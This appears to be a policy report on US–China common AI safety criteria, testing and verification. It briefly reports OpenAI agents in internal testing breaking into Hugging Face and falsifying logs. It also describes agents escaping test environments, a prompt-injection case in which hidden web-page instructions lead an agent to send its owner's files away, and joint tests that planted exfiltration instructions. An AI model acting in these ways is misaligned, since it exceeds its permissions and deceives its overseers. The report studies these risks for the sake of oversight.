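| Loss of human control | Monitoring under the accord; voluntary practices for agents | Companies and federal agencies set them; not enforceable | Policy on detecting and blocking improper agent behaviour | CAC and two other agencies set it; mandatory standard still in draft |
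| Military use | 2024 statement on nuclear weapons; Bessent's account of a wider understanding | The president, for US forces | 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | The central leadership, for Chinese forces |
| Content control | No general federal rule on political content | Developers set their own policies | "Core socialist values" and a list of banned content | CAC and other regulators set and enforce it |
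| Testing before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies set it; not enforceable | Security assessment and filing for influential public services | CAC sets and enforces it |
| Legal force | Voluntary at federal level; binding in some states | State authorities | Binding for public services; voluntary for frontier thresholds | CAC and other regulators |

A deal on civilian criteria would probably not affect military systems. The companies' promises and the CAC's rules cover civilian developers and services, while each government directs its own armed forces. Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin.

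### The same danger, measured differently

The United States and China can both test for chemical weapons risks and learn different things. When Siddiqui and colleagues examined CAICT's safety tests, hazardous chemicals were one of more than 20 items. CAICT had placed them under "content security", in a subcategory for illegal material that also included gambling and pornography. Such a test shows whether a model produces forbidden text, while an uplift test shows whether it would help somebody do something they otherwise could not.

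A model could pass a content test and fail an uplift test if it refused every question that named a nerve agent but explained each step of an innocent-looking synthesis. A model that recited a dangerous recipe from a public textbook might do the reverse, since the recipe would add little to what the user could already find. DualChem covers ambiguous cases, where the same process can make a useful substance or a harmful one.

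The gap has probably narrowed. CAICT later renamed the category, and the Shanghai framework uses thresholds much like the American ones for biological and chemical dangers. But the rules the CAC enforces are the ones on content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how China could extend its existing generative AI requirements to make tests for dangerous abilities compulsory. This would require no new regulator and would give American negotiators a legally binding Chinese criterion to compare with their own.

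Both sides consider cyber misuse dangerous, but each is especially worried about the other's models. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. Bessent has made a similar complaint about Chinese models. The two governments could probably agree that criminals should not have such tools. They would find it harder to accept a limit on the models' cyber capabilities, because both want those capabilities for their own defence and intelligence services.

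The two sides have least in common on content control, and American negotiators could not promise much because the US Constitution sharply limits the government's power to ban political speech. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary on Framework 3.0, lists several risks that it did not find in American documents, including threats to national ideology, "cognitive warfare" and harm to cultural diversity. It concludes that Beijing includes all the catastrophic risks that Washington discusses and adds its own. If so, negotiators could work on the shared risks and leave the additions to national law.

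One of these additions, in Framework 3.0, treats supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. It would be hard to leave aside, because a Chinese negotiator could cite it to bring chips into a discussion of safety criteria, even though both governments have so far mostly kept the two subjects apart.

### What comparisons of the documents found

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read them in the original languages, picked out 430 passages and sorted these by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most of the material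 agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

Overlap between the American and Chinese criteria was rated strong on the risks of unreliable systems and of telling users too little, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting a wide range of people. It was rated moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and outside audits, and weak on liability, disclosure and privacy. Agreement was therefore strongest on fairly uncontroversial subjects and only partial on the subjects that joint guardrails would need to cover.

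Documents from both countries include outside audits, but the moderate grade for this criterion conceals a difference in purpose. American companies promised independent testing as a check on developers, partly because outsiders may find problems that a developer misses. A white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba treated outside testing as an option for firms that lack the capacity to test their own models. Anthropic has also proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Beijing has made no such proposal and relies instead on legal duties, standards and state-backed testing.

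Parts of the study are out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, many of them from an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. The researchers left out state laws, which are now the main source of binding American rules on frontier models. They classified passages through careful reading and discussion but did not calculate how often two readers agreed. Repeating the study today would probably show more agreement about agents that escape control, and less about how far a national government should require testing.

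*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading figures in both countries. Some figures on each side feared a loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The collection cannot show how common these fears are or whether they influence policy.

Company practice seems to differ more than expert opinion. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews comparative work which found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but had not adopted it systematically by late 2025. It also notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests had moved closer to American and British ones. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ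 in how they frame and rank them. He is well placed to judge, but his organisation also works to bring the two sides together.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a further obstacle in that existing frameworks sort risks differently. The European Union's AI Act classifies uses, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses the setting in which people use a system, and some developers start from what the model can do. Comparing labels can therefore miss real agreement or suggest agreement that doesn't exist.

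Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests that matter for national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, while standards bodies handle ordinary product safety, such as reliability. This seems sensible, since companies selling in both markets have commercial reasons to want common reliability tests whatever happens in the official talks.

### Red lines drawn by scientists

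The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which scientists from China, the United States and other countries try to write the kind of limits that governments have avoided. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
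- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- It should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

These are better starting points for negotiators than a general promise of safety, but most would need more work before a tester could apply them. "Unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgment. The line on cyberattacks also depends on both what a model can do and the damage it causes, but a developer needs to know that a model is too dangerous before the damage happens. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs, yet whether they crossed the line would depend partly on how much damage they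 did.

Scientists also cannot make anyone follow their recommendations. In 2023 the group asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but neither the accord nor the Chinese framework sets such a minimum.

The group's latest statement is narrower, which may make it more useful to officials. In London in April 2026, participants warned that within a year, non-state actors with limited skills might gain some of the cyberattack methods states use. They called for joint work against AI cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This is close to the goal Bessent set for the official talks in May, and neither government would have to give up any of its own capabilities to pursue it.

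### Do both sides mean the same thing by "human control"?

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported. The governments could easily put such a phrase in a joint text but might then disagree about which events violated it.

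The clearest American definition is that of a "control incident", in guidance that NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant action that undermines its operator's rules or safeguards, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. China's May policy on agents requires developers to be able to intervene and says that users should keep the final decision.

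Both sides would call it a loss of control if an agent left its test environment and attacked an outside company. On 1 September the Chinese regulator Wang Lihong urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The accord addressed the same danger four weeks later, and the October guidance did so within another three weeks. The two sides also recommend similar safeguards. The American guidance and Framework 3.0 both say that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task. Loss of control is probably the most promising subject for a first common criterion.

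Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends its owner's files to the attacker. This is not a control incident under the American definition, because an attacker directed the agent. The Chinese policy calls for developers to guard against data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and improper agent behaviour, so Chinese officials might well count this as a control incident.

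An agent might also sign a contract within the limits its operator had set but without asking the user. The operator would still have control in the American sense, but the user would have lost the final decision that the Chinese policy is meant to protect.

The hardest case is a company that tells an AI system to design its successor. The American definition does not apply, because the operator gave the instruction. The IDAIS red line would also allow it, as long as people explicitly approved and helped. The preface to Framework 3.0 raises the possibility that self-improving AI could advance beyond what humans can foresee and control, which could happen even if a company had authorised every step. Many American researchers share this concern, but the October guidance is about incidents during training and testing and does not address it.

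"Control" can also mean control by the state. The South Korean commentary argues that Washington worries about technology escaping human control, while Beijing worries about it escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is too simple, because Chinese officials clearly also worry about agents escaping their operators. But it fits China's content rules, under which a chatbot can do exactly what its user and developer want and still break the law.

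The Chinese word for "controllable" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings in policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was talking about preventing misuse and loss of control. In Chinese technology policy, however, the same word often describes supplies that foreign governments cannot cut off, so another official could use Guo's phrase to object to American chip rules.

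TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the military understanding Bessent described is just as vague. Officials could avoid much of this trouble by specifying who must be able to do what. For example, both governments could require that an operator be able to shut down any agent during testing, and that nobody restart it until a named person has confirmed that the safeguards work. The October guidance already recommends shutdown policies and checks before a restart. An auditor in either country could check whether a developer had followed such a rule, even if the governments never agreed on a general definition of human control.

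## How could common criteria be tested and verified?

An auditor can check a shutdown rule by watching somebody switch an agent off. It is harder to check a rule about what a model can do, such as a ban on releasing models that can break into a company's network without human help. The result depends on how the testers set up the test, and a developer might keep its most dangerous model from them.

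### Four degrees of convergence

Washington and Beijing could bring their criteria together to four different degrees, and each would require them to reveal different things.

Shared definitions would require the least disclosure, since each side would reveal only how it understands a term, and much of that is already in its published guidance. Officials would agree, for example, on whether an agent hijacked by hidden instructions on a web page counts as a loss of control. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported, and common definitions would help do that.

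Shared test methods would let both countries give their models the same tasks under the same conditions. A government could keep its scores private, but it would have to share the tasks and perhaps the techniques its testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities. In a cyber test, the tasks might reveal which attacks the government worries about most.

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. To rely on a score, the recipient would need to know which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use, and would probably want to read some of the test records. From this information, the recipient would learn roughly how capable its rival's best models are and where they fail.

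Common limits would commit both countries to stopping at the same point. If a limit covered training, each would want evidence that the other's developers were not secretly crossing it. To provide it, both would have to disclose where their large data centres are and let someone check what happens there.

Governments can skip degrees. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, for example, is a common limit with no agreed test.

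### Which kinds of cooperation are safest between rivals?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four areas of joint work: verification, meaning ways to confirm claims about AI systems; protocols, which are written procedures such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents; infrastructure, including shared software and computers for safety research; and evaluations, which are tests of what models can do.

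The paper rates four risks in each area. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival country more than one's own, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
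| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is also fairly safe, since the parties can restrict it to specific claims. Bucknall and his colleagues do not advise against the other two areas, but they show how a test can help a rival. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find the most a model can do, and a rival that learned a new one could use it to make its own models more capable.

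Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A procedure for shutting down stray AI agents might also be simple enough to share without revealing sensitive information.

These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, and the paper does not assess the benefits of cooperation. The low ratings for verification apply to research on methods, and actual inspections would expose more, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weak points.

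By this ranking, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would begin in one of the riskier areas. The risk depends largely on what the two sides exchange. A rule on how often to repeat a test is really a protocol and reveals little, while the tasks in a cyber test could be very sensitive.

### What happened when governments tested together

Governments have already tried shared test methods, though without China. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI, has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a "proof-of-concept". Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which compared test results across languages, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported in Paris. *Improving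 international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025), published under the network's new name, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants.

The same nine took part in the third exercise, on AI agents. The results came out in July 2025, alongside a network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part, although the testers used CAISI's version of a set of hacking puzzles.

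One part of the testing described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Two models acted as agents and attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the request was plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. Other innocent tasks left out an important detail, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message.

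Human annotators decided whether each agent had behaved safely, and two other AI models judged the same records.

| Model | Role | Result across languages |
|---|---|---|
| A, larger and closed | Agent | Passed about 33–57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B, smaller and open-weight | Agent | Passed about 14–35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C, large and closed | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks |
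| D, smaller and open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 23–41% of tasks |

The low pass rates partly reflect incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused or bungled an innocent task. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended this way. Each model did each task only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

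The disagreements between judges matter more for the US–China talks, because an American institute and a Chinese one could report quite different scores for the same behaviour if they used different judges. In some cases an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed the agent because it had not finished the task. The AI judges were generally more lenient than the humans, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter.

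Translation caused problems too. Testers had to translate the agents' software tools as well as their instructions. If they changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

In the other part of the exercise, British, EU and Australian testers gave two models, E and F, a hard set of 40 hacking puzzles and an easier set of 79. The models usually had ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. More randomness in the output lowered E's success rate but not F's. On the easier set, F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended on chance for more than half the puzzles.

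The testers also found little benefit in budgets above about a million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular later found that models released around November 2025 could make good use of far larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If governments had fixed a low budget in July 2025, their test would have begun to underestimate new models within about four months.

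### One cyber threshold, from definition to decision

Suppose the two governments agreed to restrict the release of any model that could take over a small company's network without human help. Testers would need a task, fixed conditions and a pass mark to apply this criterion.

AISI has built a suitable task called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

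If the pass mark were half the attempts, the developer could release the first version but not the second. However, ten attempts reveal little about how often a model would succeed in the long run. If its true completion rate is p and each attempt is independent, the chance of exactly k completions in ten attempts is

C(10,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of ten. The exact 95% interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 out of 10, the lower end is the rate at which three or more completions would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. This gives about 7–65%. For 6 out of 10, the interval is about 26–88%.

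The two intervals overlap widely, so two institutes could get these results from the same model. If the model's true completion rate were 45%, each institute would have a 27% chance of seeing three or fewer completions and a 26% chance of seeing six or more. The chance that one institute saw three or fewer and the other saw six or more would be about one in seven.

The later checkpoint probably was stronger in this case, because it also completed a second range that no model had finished before. The two results on The Last Ones alone would not establish this. Having two versions also confused outsiders. Epoch AI explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen tests of the earlier version.

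The verdict depends heavily on the pass mark.

| Rule for restricting release | After 3 of 10 | After 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one completion | Restrict | Restrict |
| Completion in at least half the attempts | Release | Restrict |
| The whole interval is above 50% | Release | Release |
| Any part of the interval is above 50% | Restrict | Restrict |

Under the third rule, the government must prove that the model is dangerous, while under the fourth, the developer must prove that it is not. With ten attempts, any result from two to eight completions is too uncertain to prove either. With 30 completions in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 21–40%, and the developer could release the model under the fourth rule. With 60 completions in 100 attempts, the interval would be roughly 50–70%, which is still borderline.

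Under the first rule, by contrast, more attempts make a model more likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 27% chance of completing the task at least once in three attempts, 65% in ten and 96% in thirty. A developer that wanted to pass would therefore ask for as few attempts as possible.

The token budget can matter more than the number of attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. The April and May tests allowed 100 million. An institute that stopped at 10 million would have scored both versions of Mythos Preview at zero and allowed their release. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps on 10 million tokens. On up to 100 million, it averaged 16.

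Tools can also change the result. Removing one tool made little difference in the 2025 exercise, probably because the remaining tools could do much the same work. In its tests with larger budgets, AISI gave models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could work longer. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the setup and how much from the models. A common test would therefore have to specify the tools and any hints.

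Even the difficulty of the task is uncertain. AISI estimated in April that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but its research paper on the range gives 14. If a threshold applied to attacks that take an expert more than 15 hours, The Last Ones would count under the April estimate but not under the paper's.

A sensible rule would fix all these conditions before testing starts and identify the model by a cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody could swap in another checkpoint. Testing could begin with ten attempts. If between two and eight succeeded, the testers would run ninety more, and release would wait for the results. A statistician would need to adjust the margins to account for the second round. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Runs of AISI's smaller cyber tasks cost less than $60 each on 50 million tokens. If an attempt at the range cost twice as much, ninety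 more would cost less than $11,000.

The governments would still have to agree on what the result means. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing the attack shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network once it has access, but not that it could do the same to a well-defended bank. Beijing or Washington might reasonably decide that the ability to take over weakly defended networks is dangerous enough, since many hospitals and small firms have them.

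China has a possible counterpart to the British test. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, built at Fudan University in Shanghai. Some include decoys and security software. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks when it started with only the address of an entry point, and 46.3% when it had more specific hints. On AISI's range, the same model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but that result is not comparable with Fudan's scores, which count individual tasks.

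Fudan's test is public, so American testers could run it without asking China for anything secret. But developers could train their models on the published tasks. AISI keeps its range private, which prevents this but makes its results harder for outsiders to trust. For mutual recognition, the two countries could run a public test together and each add some private tasks. They could also ask a neutral state to do the testing.

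### Finding out whether anyone is cheating

Testers can measure what a model can do only once they have it. A limit on training or on secret internal use would also require each country to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this problem into three parts: monitoring chips that inspectors know about, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. It compares eight proposals and finds that most of the attention goes to known chips.

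Four kinds of checks would cover different parts of this problem.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Figures that conflict with purchases, electricity use or released models | Anything left out that no other source reveals | Could start now | Chip numbers, locations and training plans |
| Inspections | Missing or relocated chips at known sites | Undeclared sites and much of what the chips are doing | Could start now if governments allowed access | Hardware, layout and security systems |
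| Accounting for chips and data centres | Lost shipments and large undeclared sites | Older chips with unknown owners and small sites | Satellites and trade records exist, but not a common register | Customers, suppliers and perhaps military sites |
| Secure checks of computing work | False claims about training and banned work on monitored chips | Work on chips outside the system | Mostly research and early designs | Training data, methods and model parameters |

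Declarations are the starting point for the other methods. A developer or data-centre owner would report its chips and large training runs to its government, which would pass on an agreed summary. Declarations are easy to falsify, but inspectors can compare them with other evidence.

Inspectors could visit a declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this low-tech approach could begin immediately, whereas remote location checks would need secure mechanisms on the chips. The main obstacle is political, since neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

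Accounting for chips would begin at the factory. TSMC dominates both the production of leading chips and the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only three companies make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow every new chip from production to a monitored site. But the system would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. Their paper covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

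Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but has identified sites holding only 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

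Secure checks of computing work are meant to show what the chips are doing without revealing everything about the model. In one method, a developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that it cannot alter them later. Inspectors pick stretches of the training at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them. If the result does not closely match the next snapshot, the developer has to explain why.

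Random checks are more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. If a developer falsified 5% of the stretches and inspectors repeated 50, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If it falsified only 1%, the chance would fall to about 40%.

Other checks would use equipment outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that record random samples of the data passing between servers, and sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. The two layers would be independent, so cheating one would not be enough. Each country would want to vet the devices for hidden flaws. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems openly and paying people who find weaknesses, but they say the methods for checking computing work are still at an early stage.

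### Can small clusters and better algorithms escape?

Critics of compute-based limits argue that inspectors would monitor the wrong thing. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same level of ability, and small groups of chips are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree, and they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail.

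Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre just large enough for satellites to find reliably could therefore already train a model above that threshold. If better algorithms also halved the computing needed each year, after three years the same site could do training that would take 80,000 chips today.

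A developer could also spread a secret training run over many sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as a likely way to evade a ban. Open-weight models are another problem because people can remove their safeguards, as AISI points out. A limit on training compute alone would also miss some of the danger, because a finished model can do more with a larger token budget.

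Supporters of verification reply that tracking chips from the factory works for clusters of any size. If tracking were reliable, a violator could use only chips that were already hidden when the agreement began, and those would gradually become outdated. The hidden stock could not grow, though better algorithms could still get more out of old chips.

Besides satellite images, inspectors could use building permits, sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers to find a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse. These sources are also less useful for smaller sites, because fewer people work there.

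Another reply is that delay alone is useful. The most capable models still tend to appear first at the largest companies, which have too many chips and employees to hide easily. If verification slowed the spread of a dangerous ability by a year, hospitals and utilities would have time to fix software flaws before criminals could exploit them. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, against which defences may take much longer to build.

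The two governments could also begin with limits on release, which can be checked far less intrusively. Once a developer sells access to a model or publishes its parameters, testers in the other country can often examine it themselves, as Fudan's researchers did with GPT-5.5. But limits on release would not cover a model that a company used only internally, and internal use can also cause harm, as when agents running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

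## How can third countries lose access to chips and models?

Most other countries will keep using American or Chinese AI chips and models, whatever limits Washington and Beijing agree on. Much of this access is revocable, meaning a foreign government can end it unilaterally. How much a country loses, and how fast, depends on what it was using.

| What a country uses | How access can end | What still works |
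|---|---|---|
| New chips | A government refuses or delays an export licence | Chips already delivered |
| Installed chips | The owner needs foreign permission for a new customer | The chips, for permitted uses |
| Rented cloud capacity | The provider closes the account | Whatever the customer has copied elsewhere |
| Closed models | The developer switches the model off | Nothing, until the customer moves to another model |
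| Updates and support | The supplier stops sending software, repairs or parts | The current version, until it fails or becomes unsafe |
| Investment | A foreign company or lender holds back money | Finished sites |

Chips are the hardest to take away once delivered, because an export order can't stop them from working. Closed models are the easiest, because they run on machines the developer controls, and cloud services are almost as easy to cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara's staff lost access to their email even though India had not adopted the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

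In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because people prefer to connect where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off, the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs laws and agencies that can make the companies running the hub obey.

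Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its data to trace terrorist money after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. AI has comparable hubs in Nvidia, the large American cloud companies and the few developers of leading closed models. Washington used two of these hubs in 2026, though they worked somewhat differently from SWIFT.

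### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

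Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for a smaller group of users. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

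The order concerned foreigners, but it led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic did not try to sort its users by nationality. Sorting them would have been difficult because many customers use the model through another company's software, and nobody has recorded those users' citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

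The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Officials described this method only verbally. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that the company called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

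Almost all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the problem look small. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive but did not publicly justify it in more detail. The department may have had evidence that it did not share. Still, on 12 June a foreign customer, such as a hospital or ministry that had built a service on Fable 5, could not judge whether the danger was real or how long the suspension would last. Access later returned.

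The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as a policy reversal. Until then, the administration had mostly encouraged other countries to adopt American AI.

This was a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, but an imprecise one. SWIFT could disconnect listed Iranian banks without disrupting the rest of the world's payments, whereas Anthropic had to cut off Americans to cut off foreigners. The harm to Americans probably makes Washington more reluctant to issue such orders. If AI companies verified their users' nationality, the next order would hurt fewer Americans and would be easier to issue.

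### What the November rule covers

Besides the licence requirement for five countries, the November rule places a control on data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

| | Licence for five countries | Control on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Everywhere |
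| What requires a licence | Sending advanced chips to or within the country | Giving restricted companies more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| American-owned recipients | Exempt if the supplier reports each month | Not exempt |
| Chips already installed | Covered if somebody transfers them | Also covered if their use changes |
| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case |

BIS normally writes export rules itself, but BIS (2026) announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The announcement also means that the Treasury wrote the rule while its secretary, Bessent, was preparing to talk to Beijing about AI.

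For the five countries, BIS will consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of each country's export controls, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review (2026)). A bank in Jakarta could therefore have to wait for chips because of the Indonesian customs service's conduct. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the department also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting.

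The monthly reports to BIS on American-owned recipients are a fairly pure example of the panopticon effect, since they must list who received which chips, how many, and where the chips went.

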